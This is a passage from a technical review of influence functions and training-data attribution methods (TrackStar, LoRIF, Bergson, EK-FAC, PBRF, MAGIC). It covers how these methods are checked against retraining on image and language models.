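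TrackStar represents each text $z$ by

$$\phi(z) = C^{-1/2} P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

and scores a pair of texts by the cosine of the angle between their representations. $P$ is the projection. $V$ holds the average squared gradient for each parameter, which the optimiser already tracks during training, and the division prevents a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating. $C$ is the average outer product of the resulting vectors, calculated in blocks, and stands in for the Hessian. Its inverse square root appears once for each text, so the dot product contains the full inverse.

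TrackStar departs from the influence formula in two ways. First, the cosine removes the length of each gradient, because long or unusual texts otherwise appeared influential for every query. The scores are therefore useful for ranking but don't predict a change in loss. Second, TrackStar mixes gradients from the queries into $C$, with a weight of 0.90 or 0.99, which has no counterpart in leave-one-out retraining. This suppresses whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.

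Chang and colleagues tested each part's contribution by training the model for one extra step on each of the ten top-ranked sentences for a factual query and measuring how much the probability of the target answer rose. Cosine scores without any curvature correction gave an average rise of 0.65 percentage points. Adding $C$, without the queries mixed in, increased this to 0.85, and also dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ increased it only slightly, to 0.87. The full method reached 0.90. Longer stored vectors also improved results. For models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, the improvement had begun to level off at 65,536 numbers per vector, but results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving when storage ran out.

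### Low-rank storage

LoRIF builds on LoGRA, a 2024 method that projects each layer's gradient to a smaller matrix and stores every entry. LoRIF compresses the stored gradients further by approximating this matrix as the product of two thin ones. With a fourfold reduction on each side, the GPT-2 layer above has a projected gradient of 768 by 192, or 147,456 numbers. The simplest version of LoRIF, with rank 1, stores one column and one row, or 960 numbers.

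Projected gradients of this size also make the curvature matrix a problem again, since it would need 87 gigabytes for this one layer. LoRIF finds the $r$ directions in which the training gradients vary most, using a truncated singular value decomposition. If $v_k$ is one of these directions and $\sigma_k^2$ the curvature along it, the damped inverse is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - \sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2+\lambda}\,v_k v_k^\top\Big).$$

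The estimate shrinks influence along the $r$ directions with the highest curvature and uses only the damping as the curvature in every other direction. With $r = 4{,}096$, storing the directions for this layer takes 2.4 gigabytes.

The table shows results from *LoRIF* for GPT-2 small with 232,585 training sequences and a batch of 487 queries. Accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and true outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

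| Method | Storage | Time per batch of queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB (curvature only) | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| Projected gradients, no curvature | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.06 |
| TrackStar | 575 GiB | 241 seconds | 0.26 |
| LoGRA | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |

Rank-1 storage loses a lot of information. With the same projection and $r$, removing low-rank storage raised the score from 0.21 to 0.35, but the gradients filled about 2,300 GiB. Low-rank storage is still worthwhile because the space it saves allows a larger projection. LoGRA needed 144 GiB to reach a score of 0.21.

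EK-FAC's 20 hours probably overstate how long it takes to recompute gradients. LoGRA computed, projected and stored the gradients of the same sequences in under 24 minutes, so the EK-FAC implementation's handling of full-size gradients must account for much of the difference.

For Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, building the LoRIF store for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples took between 186 and 200 hours on two H200 chips. Scoring 1,000 queries then took between 4 and 14 minutes. The more accurate version of LoRIF took 20 hours longer to prepare than LoGRA and would need about 295 batches of 1,000 queries to make up the time. Building a store for a full pretraining corpus would take much longer, because it would still require a gradient for every text.

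### Choosing between storage and repeated passes

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that supports both ways of working. In one mode, the software computes the training gradients, optionally compresses them, and writes them to disk for later queries. It can search them exactly, or faster with an approximate nearest-neighbour index. In the other mode, the user supplies the queries first, and the software reads through the training data once, keeping only the scores. This needs no compression and almost no storage, but a new query requires another pass. The user can combine either mode with K-FAC, EK-FAC, TrackStar's matrix or no curvature.

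The methods differ in how much work they need before the first query and after each new one:

| Method | Passes over the training data before any query | Work for new queries |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | None | One pass per iteration for each query, then one for the training gradients |
| LiSSA | None | A sample of points for each query, then one pass for the training gradients |
| K-FAC | One | One pass for each batch |
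| EK-FAC | Two | One pass for each batch |
| TrackStar | One to store gradients, one to fit the curvature | Read the stored gradients |
| LoRIF | One, then a decomposition of the stored gradients | Read the stored factors |

Streaming with EK-FAC suits a few queries because it avoids both the storage and the loss of detail, but a store is better for hundreds of queries that arrive over weeks. Quirke and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Using 400 retrained models, they measured an LDS of 0.26 for EK-FAC without compression and 0.18 for TrackStar with 1,024 numbers per module.

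Two shortcuts reduce the computation for any of these methods. If the model was fine-tuned with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the rest stay fixed, Bergson can restrict the gradients to those weights. The analyst can also score only a sample of the data, though the sample may not include the most influential example. Sindlinger and colleagues used Bergson on samples of about five million sentences because scoring their full corpus would have taken too much computation.

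### Does better curvature give better estimates?

A more accurate Hessian may not improve the estimate, because the influence formula rests on assumptions that neural networks violate, and the resulting errors could outweigh any gain from the better Hessian. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for the exact Hessian to be computed. They used 1,617 training images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting to measure the LDS.

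More accurate curvature generally gave more accurate influence scores. The exact Hessian gave the best scores, and the Gauss-Newton matrix was nearly as good. The Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers ranked third, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC. The differences narrowed as training approached convergence.

The approximation that added the most error to the matrix did not always lower the LDS the most. Going from EK-FAC to K-FAC, which drops the eigenvalue correction, usually added the most error, between 41% and 65% of the total in the experiments on training time and depth. But after only 10 epochs (passes through the training data), switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the drop in LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, although it added less than 4% of the error. After 1,000 epochs, that switch accounted for only 5% of the drop, while ignoring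 interactions between layers accounted for 47% and dropping the eigenvalue correction for 39%. This fits the two-weight example, in which the Gauss-Newton matrix is wrong only while the model still fits badly.

For a well-trained network, these results favour EK-FAC over K-FAC, although EK-FAC needs one extra pass over the data. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC's correction in small language models, but they used compressed gradients and judged the scores on retrieving relevant sentences. Damping makes the matrices more alike, so Hong and colleagues avoided it and instead discarded every direction with a curvature below 0.0001. The gaps they measured could therefore be smaller in ordinary use, with damping.

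The evidence for using some curvature is stronger than for any particular refinement. In the GPT-2 comparison, LoGRA and the plain dot product used projected gradients of the same size, and the curvature correction raised the LDS from 0.06 to 0.31. Even an accurate Hessian has limits, since deeper networks in the digit experiments had lower scores with every matrix, including the exact Hessian.

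## Checking the estimate against retraining, and why neural networks disagree

A leave-one-out check compares the estimated effect of removing a point with the actual change after retraining. It tests the whole estimate, including assumptions that a more accurate Hessian wouldn't fix. For small convex models, the estimated and actual changes agree closely. For neural networks, published correlations between the two range from above 0.9 to below zero. Part of that spread reflects real differences between models, and part comes from how researchers chose the points, retrained the models and dealt with random variation between runs.

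### Designing the comparison

The experimenter should pick the points to delete at random, before computing any scores, because points with extreme scores make the test too easy. Suppose a method can tell strongly helpful points from strongly harmful ones but can't rank the points within either group. If the test includes only those points, the predictions and the true effects form two distant clusters, so the correlation is high. On a random sample, where most points have small effects, the same method could do much worse.

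The two models in each comparison should start from the same parameters and train on batches in the same order, because any difference other than the deletion adds noise. Suppose the loss on a test point varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and deleting a training point raises the loss by $0.1\sigma$ on average. Measuring this rise with a standard error of half its size takes 800 independent runs with the point and 800 without it. If the two runs in each pair share a seed, and their losses have a correlation of 0.99, eight pairs are enough.

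Even paired runs leave some noise, which limits the correlation any method can reach. If half the variation in the measured effects is noise, a perfect estimate would correlate with them at only about 0.71. One can find this ceiling by splitting the seeds in half and checking how well the average effects from one half predict those from the other.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size. In the four-point regression, the removal estimates rank the points correctly and have a correlation of 0.999 with the exact effects, but two of the four are 40% too small. A check should therefore also report how large the true effects are relative to the predicted ones, for example as the slope of a line fitted to the pairs of predicted and true effects.

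### A test with 2,550 training runs

The GPT-2 small experiment in *LoRIF*, with 50 deletions and 50 seeds, meets most of these conditions. The researchers used 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text and randomly selected the 50 for deletion before computing any scores.

For each seed, the full-data model and the 50 models each trained without one passage started from the same parameters and used the same division of the data into batches of eight. When a batch contained the deleted passage, the model trained on the other seven, so the later batches stayed the same. If the code averages the loss over each batch, those seven count slightly more than usual in that step, which makes the test slightly different from pure removal. The researchers also disabled dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and made the calculations deterministic.

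They then measured how each deletion changed the loss on 487 validation passages and averaged the changes over the seeds. They computed the influence scores on all 50 full-data models and averaged those too. For each validation passage, they calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects of the 50 deletions. The mean correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377).

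The scores therefore contain real information about the effects of removing ordinary, randomly chosen points, but they rank those effects only roughly. The test measures only ranking, so the predicted changes could still be far too large or too small. Without a noise ceiling, it is hard to judge how much better another method could do. The confidence intervals account for the choice of validation passages but not for the choice of the 50 deletions, and another 50 might give a noticeably different result. An analyst usually has only one trained model, and its scores would probably do worse than scores averaged over 50 models.

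### When noise hides the effect of one point

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) give an example in *F-INE* of how much a score can depend on chance. They trained a small network on part of MNIST with two data orders that differed only in the positions of the first two images of the digit 1. One of those images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions and two other attribution methods also gave inconsistent lists of the most influential points across several seeds.

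One proposal is to define influence by a hypothesis test. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a model is trained with or without a certain training point. An observer sees the model's loss on a test point and guesses whether the training point was included. This is easy if the training point's effect is large compared with the usual variation between runs, but if the effect is tiny, the observer can do little better than chance.

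Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which the observer wrongly concludes that the point was missing, and $\beta$ the rate at which the observer fails to notice that it was missing. Lowering one error rate raises the other. When the losses with and without the point follow normal distributions with the same spread, a single number $\mu$ describes the whole trade-off:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

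where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. In this case, $\mu$ is the average effect of the deletion divided by the standard deviation between runs. With $\alpha$ fixed at 5%, an observer would miss 9% of deletions if $\mu = 3$ and 74% if $\mu = 1$. For the effect of $0.1\sigma$ in the earlier calculation, the observer would miss 94%, when blind guessing would miss 95%.

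For other distributions, one number may not be enough. Suppose deleting one training point always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by 1 percentage point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effects are equal, but someone who plans to retrain once is more likely to see an improvement from deleting the first, while someone who plans to train many models and keep the best would do better to delete the second. Panda and colleagues prove that the trade-off approaches the normal case when training consists of many nearly identical steps, which would restore a single ranking of the training points. A particular training run may not be close to that limit.

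Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retraining runs, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from gradients during training. At checkpoints, it computes the dot product between the test gradient and the gradients of a random batch, once with the point in the batch and once without it. To remove shared trends, it subtracts the same kind of dot product from a second model trained alongside the first. Then it measures how easily the two sets of numbers can be told apart. Both models train on the full dataset, so neither set comes from a model trained without the point. The algorithm measures how distinctive the point's individual training steps are and relies on the theory to connect them to the final model.

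Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B with instruction data to which they had added 50 examples biased against Joe Biden. More than 60% of those examples ranked in the top fifth by f-INE score, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. Over three training runs, the f-INE scores varied 64% less than the LESS scores, relative to their size. Stable scores are easier to act on, but they aren't necessarily accurate. Ranking the examples by length, for instance, would give the same list every time without measuring their influence.

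### The first comparisons

Koh and Liang made their main comparison with the MNIST logistic regression. They picked a misclassified test image and deleted the 500 training images with the largest influence on it, one at a time, retraining the model each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Because this model has a unique minimum, the starting point and the order of the data don't affect the final result, so there is little noise to average out.

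Their convolutional network with 2,616 parameters was a harder case because it was still improving after 500,000 training steps; another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. They deleted each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, each time training for 30,000 more steps from the existing parameters. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

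For years this was among the few pieces of evidence that influence functions work on neural networks, but it is weaker than it looks. The test used images selected by their influence scores. Warm-start retraining also keeps the new model close to the old one, which favours an estimate based on the loss near the old model's parameters. Because the network had not converged, the extra training steps would have changed the loss even if no image had been removed. Near a minimum, this change adds roughly the same amount to every measured effect, so it distorts the effects' sizes but barely alters their correlation with the estimates.

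### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks. They began with the Iris data, a set of flower measurements, using networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With one hidden layer of five units and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the rank correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, it fell to 0.51, and the Hessian had to be damped before it could be inverted. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. As depth increased, the estimates also got worse and the highest curvature rose. Replacing the exact Hessian with a stochastic solver made only a small difference, so the solver was not the main cause of the errors.

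They then repeated Koh and Liang's experiment on a similar network. The correlations were again high for the 100 most influential training images, but much lower for 100 images around the 30th percentile of the influence scores, which supports the worry about testing only extreme points. Even for the most influential training images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

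The next table gives the rank correlations for larger networks. In each case Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss, deleted the 40 most influential training images one at a time, and retrained from the existing parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
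|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlations fall from the smallest network to the largest. But with only 40 deletions, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.16, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Weight decay also helps less generally than the Iris result suggests, because three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10.

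On ImageNet, retraining was too noisy to serve as a reference. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 1.2 million photographs. For each of two test images, they deleted the 50 most influential training images one at a time and trained for two more epochs after each deletion. The correlations between the estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15. But when they trained the original model for two more epochs with nothing deleted, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Deleting one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by close to 0.679, so the low correlations can't show that the estimates were wrong.

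Basu and colleagues suggested deleting groups of points to get a stronger signal. *LoRIF* did this with GPT-2 small and the full set of 232,585 training passages. For each of ten queries, it deleted the passages with the highest or lowest scores, trained new models from three seeds, and measured the query's perplexity, which rises as a language model gets worse at predicting a text. Deleting the 128 highest-scoring passages raised perplexity by 0.87, and deleting the top quarter raised it by 13.1. Deleting the lowest-scoring quarter lowered it by 4.2, even though the models then trained for a quarter fewer steps. The scores predicted the direction of large changes, at least at the two ends of the ranking.

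### Five reasons for the disagreement

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still described the reason for the fragility as unclear, though Bae and colleagues had published the most detailed explanation the year before. Bae and colleagues started from cold-start retraining and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate. They then measured how much each of the five resulting differences changed the network's outputs.

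The first is the warm-start gap, which arises because training can reach different minima from different starting points. Take a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and two training points. The first point's loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$ and the second's is $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$. Training from $(0, 1)$ ends at $(1, 1)$, which fits both points exactly. If we delete the second point and train again from $(0, 1)$, a cold start, gradient descent goes to the nearest place where $a+b=2$, which is $(0.5, 1.5)$. If we continue from $(1, 1)$, a warm start, nothing changes, because the first point already has zero loss. Removing the second point therefore changes the parameters only under cold-start retraining. The removal estimate is zero, which matches warm-start retraining, because the second point's gradient at $(1, 1)$ is zero.

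The second difference, the proximity gap, comes from damping. Adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian is equivalent to adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$ to the retraining objective, where $\theta^s$ is the existing model's parameters. This penalty keeps the parameters closer to $\theta^s$ than ordinary retraining would.

Bae and colleagues call the third difference the non-convergence gap. If training stopped early, retraining without a point also continues the unfinished training. Suppose we stop the four-point regression at a slope of 1.5, short of its minimum at 1.9. Retraining without (2,6) lowers the slope to 1.167, a change of −0.333. But finishing the training with all four points would have raised the slope by 0.4, so the deletion accounts for −0.733. In a large network, extra training can change the model far more than the deletion does, as it did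 on ImageNet.

The remaining two differences are errors in the usual sense. The linearisation error arises because the estimate follows a straight line, and the solver error arises because conjugate gradients or LiSSA solve the linear system only approximately.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then wrote down the problem that the influence estimate solves if one accepts the first three differences and sets aside the last two. Its solution is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For full removal of a point $z$, it is

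$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac1n L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2,$$

where $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the model's output for training point $i$.

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. It uses the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a loss rises above its own tangent. If $\ell_i(u)$ is the loss on point $i$ when the output is $u$, and $u^s$ is the existing model's output, then

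$$D_i(u,u^s) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(u^s) - \nabla \ell_i(u^s)^\top(u-u^s).$$

For half the squared error, this simplifies to $\tfrac12(u-u^s)^2$, so the penalty depends only on how far the prediction has moved, not on the label. For the usual classification loss, the effect is the same as training on the existing model's predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. The existing model minimises this term whether or not its training had finished, so unfinished training no longer causes drift.

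The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$. The first term also includes $z$, and when we add the two contributions, the curved parts cancel, leaving a constant push on the model's output for $z$ in the direction that raises the loss. The third term is the penalty that corresponds to damping.

In the regression whose training stopped at a slope of 1.5, the loss gradient of (2,6) is −6 and the other three points have a total curvature of 6. Without damping, the PBRF lowers the slope by 1, to 0.5. The removal estimate uses the curvature of all four points, so it changes the slope by −6/10 = −0.6. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the two changes shrink to −0.857 and −0.545. The PBRF change also differs from the −0.733 that deletion causes in the fully trained model, because the unfinished model misses (2,6) by 3 instead of 2.2, which makes the point's gradient larger in magnitude.

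The link to the influence estimate follows from a quadratic approximation. Let $\Delta$ be the displacement from $\theta^s$. For small displacements, the first term is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top G\Delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the second is about $-\tfrac1n\nabla L(z,\theta^s)^\top\Delta$ plus a constant. The minimum is at

$$\Delta = \frac1n\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s),$$

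which is the removal estimate with the Gauss-Newton matrix and damping.

### How closely the estimates match the PBRF

To measure the five differences, Bae and colleagues trained models for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling. They deleted 20 random training points, one at a time, and ran the warm-start and PBRF versions for half as many epochs as the original training. For logistic regression, all five differences were small. For the neural networks, the first three were larger than the linearisation and solver errors, usually by at least a factor of ten. In a small language model trained for only ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

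The table gives the correlations Bae and colleagues found on MNIST between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss. Each comparison has one row for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and one for the rank correlation.

| Compared with | Correlation | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
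| Cold-start retraining | Rank | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Warm-start retraining | Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Warm-start retraining | Rank | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| PBRF | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PBRF | Rank | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The estimates match the PBRF well but retraining poorly. The individual retraining figures are less reliable than this overall pattern. For the multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, the cold-start correlation is −0.55 but the rank correlation is 0.01, so a few extreme values must produce most of the negative correlation. Each cold-start effect also comes from a single run, so it includes the noise that *LoRIF* reduced by averaging over 50 seeds. These experiments therefore don't show how well the estimates would predict the average effect of deleting a point.

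Bae and colleagues also found that more weight decay reduced all five differences, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, since very wide networks behave more like linear models. Damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Deleting more points at once sharply increased the linearisation error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

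The two studies also seem to conflict over warm starts. Basu and colleagues compared retraining from scratch with retraining from the existing parameters (a warm start) and found that influence estimates correlated about equally well with both. Bae and colleagues point out that earlier tests used strong weight decay or trained to convergence, which makes the two kinds of retraining more alike. This would explain the conflict. However, the difference between the two kinds of retraining can't account for the low correlations Basu and colleagues found, because their main tests all used warm starts.

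### Which assumptions fail as training continues

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues examined the assumptions behind influence functions in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) and concluded that the problems with most of them can be fixed. Like Geertsema and Geertsema, they show that the influence formula doesn't require convexity, only an invertible Hessian. Their version also covers models whose training stopped early. For any small change in a point's weight, there is exactly one nearby set of parameters at which the gradient has the same value as before, and the formula gives the direction from the original parameters to the new ones. If the original model was at a local minimum, the new one is too, although retraining may not find it.

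A more practical problem is that the Hessian may have no inverse. One can hold the parameters fixed in the flat directions and compute influence only along those with substantial positive or negative curvature. Damping is the usual alternative, but it may have to be very strong. In one image network, the regularisation was around 0.0001 and the most negative curvature was about −5, so making the matrix positive definite would take damping above 5. Some methods also ignore the path training took or treat its steps as independent, and Schioppa and colleagues derive a correction for this.

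Schioppa and colleagues found no way to repair the assumption that a small change in a training point's weight leads to a proportionally small change in the final model. In a direction with a curvature of −5, each gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies the gap between two models by 1.05, so after 100 steps the gap is about 130 times as wide. They prove a general upper limit on the gap, which grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over the steps. For a fixed number of steps, this limit is still proportional to the change in weight. But as training gets longer, the range of weight changes over which a linear approximation is accurate may become smaller than the $1/n$ needed to remove a point.

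They also measured the divergence, since models could diverge more slowly than the upper limit allows. They took partly trained models, gave 16 training points extra weight, and continued training with the same batches in the same order. In both BERT, a language model being fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the distance from the unmodified model grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

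Another experiment, by Schioppa and colleagues, tracked the accuracy of influence scores during training. They lowered the weight of one training point at a time, for 32 points, and measured the loss on 16 test points. For BERT, the correlation between scores and actual changes in loss was high after a few steps, but it fell quickly and then stayed near zero. For the ResNet, it was never high and declined steadily. However, they subtracted a hundredth of the point's loss at every step, which is a much larger change than deleting the point. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it is 500 times larger. The effect of a smaller change might have stayed predictable for longer.

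*LoRIF* suggests that Schioppa and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers should judge influence functions only by a limited number of further training steps, not by retraining. Its models were trained from scratch for three epochs, and the scores still had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the average effects. One possible reason is that much of the divergence in a single pair of runs is random and cancels out over many seeds, leaving a smaller effect that the scores can partly predict. This idea is central to the distributional account of influence.

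### Whether the PBRF is what users need

Basu and colleagues call influence functions "fragile", while Bae and colleagues argue that they accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, rather than the effect of retraining. Experiments with the PBRF partly support Bae and colleagues, because the linearisation and solver errors could have been large but were not for most of the networks. However, Bae and colleagues built the PBRF from the approximations in the influence estimate, so close agreement confirms that the calculation works as intended but doesn't establish that anyone needs the result.

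Developers of attribution methods can use the PBRF as a reference to test a solver or a curvature approximation without the noise and drift of ordinary retraining. It may also be enough for finding mislabelled points, which requires only that those points rank near the top. Bae and colleagues list this among the uses that don't depend on exact retraining.

It also suits someone who wants to correct an existing model with a little more training. Schioppa and colleagues tested this on wrong predictions. For each one, they changed the labels of the 50 training points that most supported it to the test point's correct label, then trained for up to 50 more steps. For BERT, this corrected errors far more often than relabelling random points with the same original label. For the ResNet, whose scores had predicted the short-term changes less well, the success rate rose by only 2%.

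The PBRF is a poor substitute for retraining when the question is how the model would have turned out had it never seen a point. In the two-parameter example, the second training point moved $a$ from 0.5 to 1, yet its PBRF effect is zero because the finished model fits it perfectly. Large networks fit many of their training points almost perfectly, so an analyst relying on the PBRF could wrongly conclude that those points contributed nothing. Similarly, a company that wants to know what a vendor's records added to its model needs to compare models trained from the start with and without them. Agreement with the PBRF is no evidence about that difference, so the company has to check the scores against cold-start retraining, with enough seeds or large enough groups of records to distinguish the effect from noise.

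## Differentiating through the training run instead

The influence formula uses only the trained model and the curvature of the loss around it. It leaves out the path training took, which matters if training stopped early or could have ended at a different minimum. The alternative is to weight a training point from the first step onward and differentiate through the whole run with respect to that weight. The result is a metagradient, a derivative of the trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training.

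### The chain rule, backward through the steps

Let $w_i$ multiply the loss of training point $z_i$ whenever the point appears in a batch. Every weight is 1 in the ordinary run, and $w_i = 0$ removes the point. With gradient descent, a learning rate of $\eta$ and batches $B_t$ of $b$ points, training is the sequence

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t} w_i\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t), \qquad t = 0,\dots,T-1.$$

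The output of interest, such as a test loss, is $f(w) = \phi(\theta_T)$. The metagradient is the list of derivatives $\partial f/\partial w_i$. Removing $z_i$ lowers its weight $w_i$ by 1, so the estimated change in $f$ is $-\partial f/\partial w_i$.

A weight shifts the parameters at every step that uses its point, and each shift then passes through all the later steps. Let $\Delta_t$ be the sensitivity of the final output to the parameters at step $t$, and let $H_t$ be the Hessian of the loss on batch $B_t$. The chain rule gives

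$$\Delta_T = \nabla\phi(\theta_T), \qquad \Delta_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{t\,:\,i\in B_t} \Delta_{t+1}^\top \nabla L(z_i,\theta_t).$$

The calculation starts at the end of training and works back to the first step. It multiplies $H_t$ by vectors but never inverts it, so it needs no damping, and the gradient doesn't have to be zero when training ends.

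Two steps on the four-point regression show the whole procedure. Start at a slope of 0 and use all four points in each step, with a learning rate of 0.2. The slope moves to 0.95 and then to 1.425. To find the derivative of the final slope with respect to the weight of (2,6), work backward:

- The output is the slope itself, so $\Delta_2 = 1$.
- In the second step, the point's share of the gradient is $(4 \times 0.95 - 12)/4 = -2.05$, so its weight contributes $0.2 \times 2.05 = 0.41$.
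- Any shift in the slope before that step shrinks by a factor of $1 - 0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.5$, so $\Delta_1 = 0.5$.
- In the first step, the point's share is −3, so its weight contributes $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 3 = 0.3$.

The derivative is 0.71, so the estimated effect of removal is −0.71. Repeating the two steps with the point's weight at zero gives a slope of 0.595, an actual change of −0.83. The derivative is exact, but the estimate is off because it follows a straight line from $w=1$ to $w=0$, while the final slope is a curved function of the weight, $(0.35 + 0.6w)(1.7 - 0.2w)$.

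### MAGIC and the REPLAY algorithm

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) apply this calculation to real networks. They fix the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that a given set of weights on the training points always produces the same model. Their formulation also covers optimisers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients. The state updated at each step then includes these averages as well as the parameters, and they apply the chain rule to the whole state.

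The first obstacle is memory, because the backward pass needs the training states in reverse order. With Adam, each state holds three numbers per parameter. At four bytes per number, storing the states of a model with two billion parameters takes 24 gigabytes per step, or 24 terabytes for a thousand steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that stores only a few states at a time and recovers the others by rerunning parts of training. For a run of $T$ steps, the number of stored states grows like $\log T$, and the computation takes on the order of $T + T\log T$ training steps.

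In practice, computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on one A100 chip. Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single test image. But those methods can reuse most of their computation across test images, while MAGIC needs a new pass for every output. A thousand test images would therefore take MAGIC about 250 hours.

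The second obstacle is that even an exact derivative may be useless. MAGIC requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the metagradient only slightly. Doubling a small increase in a point's weight should then roughly double its effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and no method that adds up scores for individual points can predict their results well. Engstrom and colleagues describe ways to make a recipe smooth, though finding a version that works can take effort. Ilyas and Engstrom also found a simple workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The metagradient then leaves out whatever the model learned in those steps.

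### Predicting the effect of removing random subsets

Researchers usually test these methods, too, with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. The method predicts each model's output by adding up the estimated effects of removing the points left out of its training subset. Researchers usually average the score over many test points.

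Ilyas and Engstrom measured an LDS of 0.96 for MAGIC on ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with a random 1% of the training data removed, compared with 0.25 for the best baseline. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on instructions with a small adapter, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the baselines did no better than chance. MAGIC's predicted losses were also about the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. The scores fell as the share of data removed grew towards 20%, as one would expect from a linear estimate.

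Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. On ResNet-9, exact metagradients scored 0.91 when 1% of the data was missing and 0.78 when 5% was. On a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, both scores were above 0.99. Ilyas is also an author of that paper, so it is not an independent check, but it does show that the high accuracy is not limited to one set of experiments. The estimates for the image network were, however, less accurate than the first result suggested.

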